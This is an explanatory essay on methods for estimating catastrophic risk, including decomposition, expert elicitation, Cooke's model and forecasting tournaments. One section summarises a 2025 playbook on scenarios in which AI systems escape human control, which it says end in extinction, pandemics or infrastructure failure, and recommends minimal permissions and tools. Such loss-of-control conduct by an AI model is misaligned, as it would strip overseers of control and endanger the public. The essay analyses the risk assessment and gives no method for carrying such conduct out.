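They separated the uncertainties they could describe with probabilities from those they could not. Past measurements supported a probability distribution for the steady part of sea-level rise, which comes from processes such as the expansion of warming water. For a sudden acceleration caused by melting ice sheets, they used only a range, from 0 to 30 millimetres a year, starting at any time between 2010 and 2100. They also used ranges for the life of the terminal (30 to 100 years) and for the yearly chance of flooding that would force the port to act (5% to 50%). When in doubt, they preferred a range, because treating a well-understood quantity as deeply uncertain only adds computation, while assigning probabilities to a poorly understood one can produce a policy that fails in futures nobody examined.

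The researchers also analysed the decision in the conventional way, with probabilities for the rise in sea level, including any sudden acceleration. The two methods led to similar recommendations, so robust decision making did not lead to a better policy in this case. It did show the port which conditions its decision depended on and which of those rested on weak evidence.

### From AI scenarios to limits on AI systems

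Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend that AI developers use scenario analysis to identify risks and other techniques to decide whether those risks are acceptable. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, goes further, starting with published scenarios and ending with recommendations for policy-makers.

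The researchers reviewed 130 works for detailed accounts of how an AI system could cause some outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of losing control of AI, taken from governance documents. They kept the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate, half by matching the scenario to an existing estimate and half by rough calculation. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war. The estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

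The final selection therefore contains the scenarios whose costs are easiest to calculate, rather than the most likely or the worst ones. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the results, because the cost of extinction is unusually simple to calculate, as it is in Hanson's asteroid example. They left out the gradual loss of human power to AI systems because its outcome is too uncertain. They also gave no likelihoods for the scenarios.

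Stix and colleagues recommend that operators check whether an AI system will be used in a high-stakes setting, remove tools that the task does not need and keep the system's permissions to a minimum. They focus on setting, tools and permissions partly because researchers do not agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

Stix and colleagues describe this framework as "inspired by" their review, but the connection is loose. They list infrastructure and military uses as high-stakes settings because each features in two scenarios. They list AI research for other reasons, including AI companies' attention to its risks. Minimum permissions were already a standard principle of computer security. The argument also lacks the premise that these limits would have prevented the disasters in the scenarios. They do not work through the 12 scenarios with and without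 the limits, and they leave the question of which safeguards are effective to future research.

A later step in the Playbook is weaker. Stix and colleagues argue that once capable AI systems have enough access to cause a disaster, society will probably face one eventually, because nobody can rule out a malfunction. But a risk that nobody can rule out may still be very small. A chance of 1 in a million per year would add up to only about 1 in 10,000 over a century.

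Some of the advice holds up without the missing premise. Removing a permission that a system does not need has almost no downside and might prevent a disaster, so it comes close to dominating the alternative. Useful permissions are a harder case because, as Stix and colleagues accept, limits make AI systems less useful. Suppose a permission is worth $10 million a year to an electricity company, and removing it would eliminate the risk of a $30 billion disaster, the least costly of the 12 kinds. Removing it is worthwhile if the disaster has more than a 1 in 3,000 chance per year. If removal would prevent only half of such disasters, the threshold is 1 in 1,500. For extinction, valued at $550 trillion, the threshold would be 1 in 55 million if removal eliminated the risk. An electricity company that accepts the extinction scenarios as relevant to its own systems would therefore give up almost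 any permission, while one that rejects them would need an estimate of how often AI systems cause blackouts.

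## Does breaking a judgement into steps make it more accurate?

An analyst who needs a number that nobody has measured, such as how often AI systems might cause blackouts, can ask an expert for it directly, or ask for several smaller judgements and combine them. Researchers call the second method *decomposition*, and chains of premises and fault trees both use it. Researchers have tested whether decomposition makes people more accurate, at first using questions with known answers.

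### Guessing large numbers in steps

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton business school. They randomly assigned half of each class to answer questions directly and the other half to answer the same questions in steps that the researchers had written. To work out how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, for example, the second group estimated the population, the share of people who smoked or chewed tobacco, how much each of them used, how much tobacco went into each product, and the share of the crop sold abroad.

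The researchers measured errors by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. If the answer is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 are both wrong by a factor of 5. The students who worked in steps did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and had a larger median error in only one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from steps.

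The improvement was largest where the students knew least. They could already estimate the number of American families to within a factor of about 1.3, so steps added almost nothing. They knew far less about how many handwritten postcards advertising chewing gum Philadelphia schools had sent in to a radio contest (66.5 million). In one group, the median error on that question fell from a factor of 831 to 148, which was still too large for the answer to be useful.

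MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, proposed that breaking a judgement into steps helps only when the number being estimated is both extreme and uncertain. People have little feeling for very large numbers, and steps can replace them with percentages and other numbers of a more familiar size. For example, the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

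They tested the idea with 10 questions and 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. They again randomly assigned people to answer directly or work in steps.

| Question | Correct answer | Average error factor, direct | Average error factor, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
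| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat harvest (bushels) | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

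Breaking the problem into steps reduced the error on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, and increased it on three of the four with small answers. The evidence that steps increase error depends heavily on the question about Argentine immigrants, the only one where steps did worse by more than chance could easily explain. That question was about a few thousand people, but its steps began with the population of the United States, which is in the hundreds of millions. The median estimate of that population was wrong by a factor of about two. The researchers point out that an analyst doing real work would look it up.

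Working in steps also made people slightly less overconfident. Those who worked in steps expected 33% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 9% did. For people who answered directly, the figures were 39% and 11%.

### When errors cancel and when they compound

A common argument for decomposition is that errors in the parts tend to cancel. If one part is too high by a factor of 1.2 and another is too low by the same factor, their product is correct. But if both are too high by a factor of 1.2, the product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the true value, or 44% too high.

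Suppose a calculation multiplies *k* parts, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor *f*. (Here "typically" means by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, on which errors that multiply can be added.) Then:

- if the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of *f* to the power √*k*
- if the errors always go the same way by the same factor, the product is wrong by a factor of *f* to the power *k*

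If a judgement is split into four parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, their product is typically wrong by a factor of 4 when the errors are independent and 16 when they all go in the same direction. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of 10 would be less accurate than the product in the first case and more accurate in the second. Errors therefore build up even when they are independent, though more slowly. Splitting a judgement is worthwhile if people know the parts well enough, compared with the whole, to outweigh this build-up.

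Errors in a chain of probabilities are often in the same direction, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, because the same cautious person estimates every probability.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to catastrophes. All the questions were about quantities with known answers, such as wheat harvests, and most people have some experience of cars, shoes and cigarettes to draw on. When an analyst splits up the probability of an unprecedented event, the parts are often probabilities that nobody has measured either. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have the same trouble with very small numbers and to guess too high. They mention the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, about 1 in 100 million, but did not test a question of that kind.

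### Training people to forecast

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in forecasting world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, with 199 questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012.

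They used the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, not just for the event itself. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and a forecaster who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

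In the first year there were two courses, each lasting about 45 minutes. *Scenario training* taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change, building scenarios that contradict themselves, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that sum to more than 1. *Probability training* taught people to look for a comparison class (a set of similar past cases) and to average estimates from polls, models and experts. It also warned them about overconfidence and other common errors.

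Mellers and colleagues found that both courses improved accuracy and that probability training improved it more. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). Forecasts made midway through the time a question was open scored 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36, so scenario training made no visible difference for this group at that stage.

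In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same year but counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. In this smaller sample of 384, the two courses did equally well. Untrained forecasters averaged 0.42, and both trained groups averaged 0.38. On yes-or-no questions, that is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 54% to 56% every time. The team then merged the two courses into one and later added material on political reasoning. The combined training improved scores by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three years. These gains are small but impressive for a course of less than an hour.

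The tournament is good evidence that people can learn to forecast better. It is weaker evidence that decomposition helps, because decision trees were one item in a course that also covered coherence, assumptions and bias, and nobody tested the trees separately.

### Imagining the break-up of Canada

Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the Good Judgment Project, had earlier found that scenarios could make experts' forecasts worse. He spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from political and economic experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Foxes usually forecast better.

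In one exercise, experts judged whether Canada would break up, when Quebec was facing a referendum on separation. Their probabilities for the basic question summed to 1, as they should. Tetlock then divided the future into many detailed scenarios, combining separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities now summed to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09.

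The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), adds that the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. Their knowledge probably made it easier to fill in a path to each outcome. Tetlock's explanation is that vivid images and plausible plots make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Hedgehogs avoided much of the error because they dismissed the odd scenarios, though dismissing such scenarios would not always serve them well.

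Even after the probabilities were adjusted to sum to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. The food example shows how this can happen. Suppose an adviser gives a 10% chance that the country will run out of food and a 90% chance that it won't. Asked about five separate routes to famine, she gives each of them 8%, or 40% in total, and leaves the chance of no famine at 90%. Dividing everything by 1.3 brings the total down from 130% to 100%, but the chance of famine is now 31%, about three times her first estimate, although she has received no new information.

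Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, and Caplan reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. Two topics are too few to show that scenarios usually lower accuracy. If Canada had broken up, the foxes' inflated probabilities would have looked more accurate. But probabilities that sum to 2.09 are wrong whatever happens, so the exercise is better evidence of incoherence than of poor foresight.

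The Good Judgment Project's scenario training included warnings not to let probabilities total more than 100% or expect too much change, the mistakes that Tetlock's experts made. These warnings may explain why scenarios helped the project's forecasters but hurt Tetlock's experts, though no experiment has compared scenario training with and without them. Until one does, a government that asks its advisers to imagine detailed disasters should at least have them check as they go that their probabilities don't total more than 100%.

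### Two ways that detail raises a probability

Two separate effects could have misled Tetlock's experts. One is the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. A suspension can't be less likely than an invasion followed by a suspension, because relations could also break down for other reasons. Adding the invasion made the scenario less likely but easier to believe, because it supplied a cause for the suspension.

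The *unpacking effect* is people's tendency to give a category a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately than when they judge it as a whole. In an experiment Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students estimated the share of deaths in the United States due to different causes. On average, they attributed 58% to natural causes as a whole, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes summed to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when they judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

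More than nine in ten American deaths had natural causes, so the separate estimates were closer to the truth for natural deaths and further from it for unnatural ones. Unpacking raises an estimate whether or not it was too low. It can correct people's neglect of the causes hidden in a pruned fault tree, or it can exaggerate a danger they already overrate. For an unprecedented disaster, there are no death statistics to show which is happening.

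The two effects help in choosing a kind of decomposition. A chain of premises protects against the conjunction fallacy, because a product of probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them. If the forecasters at the conference had estimated the chance of an invasion, then the chance of a suspension after one, and multiplied the two, they could not have made the combination more likely than the invasion. But a chain does not protect against unpacking, which affects analysts who add up a long list of separate routes.

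### How weak is the evidence?

In a 2006 review quoted by the writer niplav (2024), Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research on decomposition from the previous 25 years. Few researchers had compared it with a control group that made the same forecasts without breaking them down. Many had recommended it on faith, or because it leaves a record that people can inspect and defend. The reviewers also cite a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the smaller judgements are less familiar or more complicated than the original one, or if answering so many questions tires people out.

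The tasks in the review where breaking a judgement into steps helped are rather unlike assessing catastrophic risk. In one, people predicted the next values in a data series more accurately when they estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. Niplav points out that this is very different from multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events.

The early experiments also have limits. MacGregor and Armstrong had 280 participants but only ten questions, so their results are much better evidence about those ten than about questions in general. They also moved the boundary for an "extreme" number from eight digits to seven after analysing the earlier studies. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the steps, whereas risk analysts normally have to devise their own. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students break down two problems for themselves and gave 11 others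 ready-made steps. The students who made their own did worse on both problems, although the difference could have been due to chance.

Supporters can answer some of this criticism with newer tests that use probabilities. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) compares people's direct forecasts about politics, products and sports with forecasts recalculated from their answers to component questions. Three of the four recombination methods were more accurate than the direct forecasts. Recombining narrowed the spread of forecasts among people who knew less about a subject, which improved their average Brier score. Narrowing the spread helps if extreme forecasts are mostly mistakes, as they may be for a football match, but for a disaster with a true probability of 1 in 100,000, an extreme forecast could be the most accurate.

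Niplav tested decomposition on GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, using 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The model either gave a probability directly or first listed the factors that were necessary and sufficient for the event, then combined their probabilities using the chain rule. Niplav scored the forecasts by the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, where 0 is perfect. The model scored −0.206 with decomposition and −0.439 without it. Niplav had been 75% sure that the direct forecasts would score better, expecting multiplication to push the probabilities too close to zero, but changed position after seeing the result.

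This was not a fair comparison, though, because the model could write only a number in the direct version. The gain may have come from letting the model reason at all. Niplav accepts this possibility and gives a 55% chance that a plain instruction to think step by step would do better than decomposition. Armstrong and colleagues' study of students raises the same doubt. Students who answered directly could write out their own steps, but few wrote down any calculations, so those who answered in steps may simply have thought harder.

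A test of decomposition itself would need to give forecasters the same documents and the same time to think, whether or not they split the question into parts. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent split each of 500 questions into three to five subquestions. The research for the subquestions took place two days after the research for the main questions, so a forecaster who answered the subquestions had two more days of news and the results of several extra searches.

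Another reply is that these studies show analysts when to use decomposition, which is more useful than a general verdict. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend first checking how uncertain people are about the answer. If they are very uncertain, the analyst gives the question to about 20 people to see whether the answer is likely to be extreme, then compares how much people disagree about the whole and about the parts. She uses decomposition only if it brings people's answers closer together. This is sensible advice for sales figures and harvests. But anyone who gives this reply also accepts the critics' main point, that an analyst who routinely breaks down every hard question will sometimes make her answer worse.

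### Questions that nobody will score

Questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores. People estimating the risk of a worldwide famine over the next fifty years get no such feedback. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone in his earlier tournaments could do much better than chance on questions about five years ahead, and that those who did were no better than a formula that extended recent trends.

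The training may also be least useful where data are scarcest. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Using comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) was the only principle significantly associated with better scores. Thinking about "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" (rare events with very large effects) was not significantly associated with accuracy. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so this does not prove that comparison classes caused the improvement. But if they did, the benefit is hard to get for a catastrophe with no similar past cases.

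Even when a rare event does happen, it can be a misleading test of a forecasting method. In 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organisers counted this as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned the same scores. One result is too little reason to prefer untrained forecasters, but a real catastrophe would also provide only one.

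Analysts can still score some of the parts. A worldwide harvest collapse may never happen, but poor harvests do, and after each one the government can check whether exporting countries restricted sales. If its advisers give a 30% chance of new export bans after a poor harvest, and bans follow eight out of ten poor harvests, the government learns that this premise is badly wrong. It learns less about a collapse, when exporters would be under far more pressure. Applying results from small crises to large ones is a further judgement, which analysts should list among their premises.

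Agreement between people's estimates can mislead when it is used to judge the parts that nobody can score, as it is in MacGregor and Armstrong's procedure. The correct answer to their question about car accidents was 24.1 million, but the middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million. People who worked in steps disagreed more, but the middle half of their answers, from 1.2 million to 63 million, contained the correct answer. An analyst who relied on agreement would have chosen the direct guesses.

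## How expert judgement and common sense compare

Advisers can agree and all be wrong, as the people who guessed the number of car accidents were, but a government with no data on worldwide famine still has to ask someone. Suppose its food analysts want to estimate the chance that exporting countries would ban grain sales after a harvest collapsed. They could ask a retired trade negotiator for his overall impression, which is an intuitive assessment. They could question a panel under fixed rules, which is structured expert judgement. Or they could build an explicit chain of reasoning, estimating first the chance that food prices would cause riots in the exporting countries, and then the chance that the riots would frighten governments into banning sales.

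| | Explicit chain | Structured expert judgement | Intuitive assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | enters only through the premises | shapes every answer | shapes the whole answer |
| Traceability | readers can challenge each step | readers can check the procedure and the answers, but not all the thinking | readers see little except the conclusion |
| Resistance to bias | prevents some errors and encourages others | reduces individual errors, but not shared ones | weak |
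| Surprising conclusions | common | rarer, since panels tend to favour the middle | rare, since people trust what seems normal |
| Scoring | possible for premises about frequent events | possible on questions with known answers | possible only if the person gives a number |

A negotiator may know from thirty years of meetings which governments panic, but be unable to explain how he knows. Helmer and Rescher wanted to use experts for this kind of knowledge, which a chain of reasoning leaves out unless someone can state it as a premise. But if the negotiator estimates a probability of 80%, a minister estimates 20%, and neither can explain why, they can only argue about whose instincts are better.

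### Delphi

RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s to collect experts' judgements without holding a meeting. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Experts answer a set of questions separately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and asks people with extreme answers to justify them. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats at least once. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior plant scientist can contradict a famous one.

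Suppose five experts put the chance of an export ban at 20%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 90%. The fifth explains that she has read the exporting countries' emergency laws, which require a ban when grain stocks fall below a fixed level. If the others did not know this, they should raise their estimates most of the way to hers. If she instead tires of being the exception and lowers hers to 40%, the panel loses the best information it had. The estimates end up closer together in both cases, so the narrowing does not show whether the panel has learned anything.

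Beard and colleagues list several ways the procedure can go wrong. Whoever picks the experts can determine the result. Some people will not change their minds whatever the evidence, which pulls the group towards them. Others adjust their answers to avoid spoiling a consensus. Discussion can also push people apart, towards the most extreme views in the group. A newer procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does not aim for consensus. Experts argue with one another directly, then submit final estimates anonymously for the organisers to combine.

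### Cooke's classical model

Delphi treats everyone on the panel as equally reliable. Roger Cooke's *classical model* tests how reliable each expert is. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers the analysts already know or will soon find out. The experts who do best on the calibration questions get the most weight on the questions of interest.

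For every question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Her three figures create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares *p*ᵢ, and let *s*ᵢ be the shares that the intervals actually contain. With *N* calibration questions,

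*D* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2*ND*)

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard tool for testing how well counts fit a prediction. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a terrible one.

An expert could be well calibrated but useless, if all her ranges are enormous. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For one question, it is

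Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that her *i*-th interval covers. (For quantities that vary by large factors, analysts measure the range on a logarithmic scale.) The analysts average this over the questions and multiply it by the calibration score to get her weight. They can also give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a minimum.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 calibration questions, then estimate what share of the country's grain imports would still arrive after a harvest collapses. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and each expert's ranges are typical of how they answer.

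| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Low, middle and high estimates | 10%, 30%, 60% | 20%, 25%, 30% |
| Information score | 0.41 | 1.78 |
| Share of the total weight | 97% | 3% |

About two of the 20 true answers should have fallen outside the confident expert's ranges, but eight did. His answers are four times as informative as the other expert's, but this does little to offset his calibration score, which is about 140 times lower. The analysts then take a weighted average of the two experts' probability distributions.

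Cooke explains the reasoning behind the model in an interview, *Building on Foundations* (2021). The experts agree in advance to accept the result as the group's answer, although they can keep their own opinions. In return, the procedure must meet four conditions. Every calculation must be open and repeatable. Nobody may judge the experts before the test. The scoring must not reward experts for giving figures they don't believe. Finally, it must be possible to prove an expert wrong from the results. Cooke calls this empirical control and considers it the most important condition. He contrasts this approach with the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. He credits the study with publishing all the experts' raw answers, which showed how widely they disagreed, but finds the way it chose its final figures "rather inscrutable".

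The obvious test of the model is whether its weights beat equal weights on questions that were not used to set them. Robert Clemen ran this test in 2008, leaving out one calibration question at a time, and found that Cooke's weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Cooke objects that the test is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly can double or triple her calibration score, so she gets extra weight on the question she got wrong.

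Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani ran a much larger test in 2014. For each of 62 studies, they divided the calibration questions in every possible way into one set for calculating the weights and another for checking them. A study with 15 questions has 32,766 such divisions. Cooke's weights did better in 72% of studies. The figure rises to 78% when the first set contains 80% of the questions, and to 84% when more recent studies are added. These figures come from Cooke, who has an obvious interest in them, but he and a colleague had checked the software against the standard program until the two agreed exactly. *Building on Foundations* also reports that averaging the experts' middle estimates gives much larger errors than combining their full distributions and taking the middle of the result, so asking for ranges is worthwhile even when a minister wants only one number.

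Cooke criticises methods that nobody has tried to validate, and says "it's getting harder to pretend that validation is impossible." Herman Kahn's war scenarios would fail Cooke's demand for empirical control, because Kahn did not offer them as predictions and no event can prove one wrong. Kahn's defenders could reply that Cooke's scores do not measure how well a scenario reveals neglected possibilities. For example, a panel can be perfectly calibrated about export bans even if nobody thought to ask it about volcanic ash.

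Calibration tests are also less informative for catastrophes. Beard and colleagues accept that Cooke's weights usually beat simple averages, but argue that nobody can calibrate experts on events without precedent. An expert who predicts next year's AI milestones well may not be good at predicting the next fifty years. One team instead asked experts about future sea-level rise twice, two years apart, to see whose answers were stable, but an expert's answer may change because they have learned something.

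### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The largest attempt to compare experts with skilled forecasters on such questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months in 2022. The organisers paid people for persuading others as well as for accuracy. By "catastrophe" they meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as one of them explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* gives the median estimates:

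| By 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

These estimates date from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The gap between experts and superforecasters, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. But even for nuclear war, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction (0.55%) was more than seven times the superforecasters' (0.074%).

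Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Two other results fit the second explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

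There are less damning explanations. Participants complained that feedback on their written comments often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning, and that other people's notes were hasty and hard to follow. Some would have preferred calls or smaller teams. The groups also differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader notes that half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

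The numbers may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a related survey, members of the public gave risks of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected the effect to be weaker among people who were used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even an effect a thousandth as strong would change superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand.

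The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 of 172 questions from the institute's forecasting tournament that now have answers. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

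The no-change formula did well partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will likewise have an excellent record until a catastrophe happens.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 25% to what happened and superforecasters gave 10%. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress do not show that they are also more likely to be right about AI and extinction. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts seem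 to have expected faster technological progress in general, which was right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Also, faster AI progress than people expected does not by itself show that the technology is more likely to kill everyone.

The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust, but found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. For now, the forecasters' records give a government no reason to prefer an estimate of 6% to one of 1%.

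### In defence of intuition

Strauch (1980), in *Risk Assessment as a Subjective Process*, argues that it is a mistake to prefer the method that depends least on anyone's opinion, as a government might if scoring cannot settle the matter. He presents judgement as protection against bad methods, which reverses the usual argument for formal methods. He wrote the paper at RAND, but the views in it were his own.

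Strauch divides an analysis into three steps: turning a real problem into a model, calculating results from it, and interpreting those results as conclusions about the problem. Formal methods govern only the second step. This limitation hardly matters for an insurer or an engineer, because their models have held up through years of testing. But for what he calls "squishy" problems, such as the effects of a new military strategy, the first step largely determines the answer, and an analyst who concentrates on the calculation may not notice this.

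Strauch compares a model to a drawing of a solid object. A cylinder as wide as it is tall, with its sides cut to a sloping edge, can look like a circle from above, a square from the front and a triangle from the side. Similarly, two models of a crisis can contradict each other and both be useful to someone who understands the crisis. He also compares formal methods to the sharp centre of human vision, and intuition to the blurred edges. People with only central vision could read, but they could not drive safely, because the danger usually comes from the side.

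Strauch uses "judgement" to mean the product of experience and hard thought, not a snap opinion, and he wants organisations to train it as armies traditionally have. He is right that no calculation can reveal a missing factor, such as the blockade that the food analysts first left out of their fault tree.

However, Strauch's own examples weaken the case. American intelligence agencies judged that the Shah of Iran would not fall because they agreed that religion was not a major force in politics. The US Navy's assessment of the risk to the spy ship *Pueblo*, which North Korea seized in 1968, relied on a similar agreement that nobody attacked ships in international waters. Strauch blames a neglected first step, but the judgement of experienced professionals failed in that step.

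The main reply to Strauch is that people need feedback to develop reliable intuition, and nobody has had feedback on unprecedented events. Drivers learn to trust their peripheral vision because they have thousands of chances to find out when they were wrong. An official who has lived through ten international crises has experience only of crises that ended peacefully. Strauch calls the human mind the best general problem solver yet devised, tested over three million years, but those tests did not include a nuclear war or an engineered plague.

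Nuclear strategy shows how badly professionals' intuition can mislead them when data are scarce. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, recalls that American planners in the Cold War worried most about a massive surprise attack. Government records released since then suggest that accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings were more likely to start a war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo because American ships were dropping depth charges to force him to the surface. Launching it required the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The incident became public only in 2002, so for forty years most strategists judged the danger without knowing about it.

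Explicit chains face the same objection, except at steps that happen often, such as false alarms in warning systems.

### One model or several perspectives

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes a way to limit the damage from a bad model while still using models. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, he contrasts two ways of making a decision. In *sequence thinking*, a person combines their best guesses in one model and accepts its conclusion. In *cluster thinking*, they look at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and then weigh the conclusions. They give little weight to a very uncertain perspective, however high the stakes it implies.

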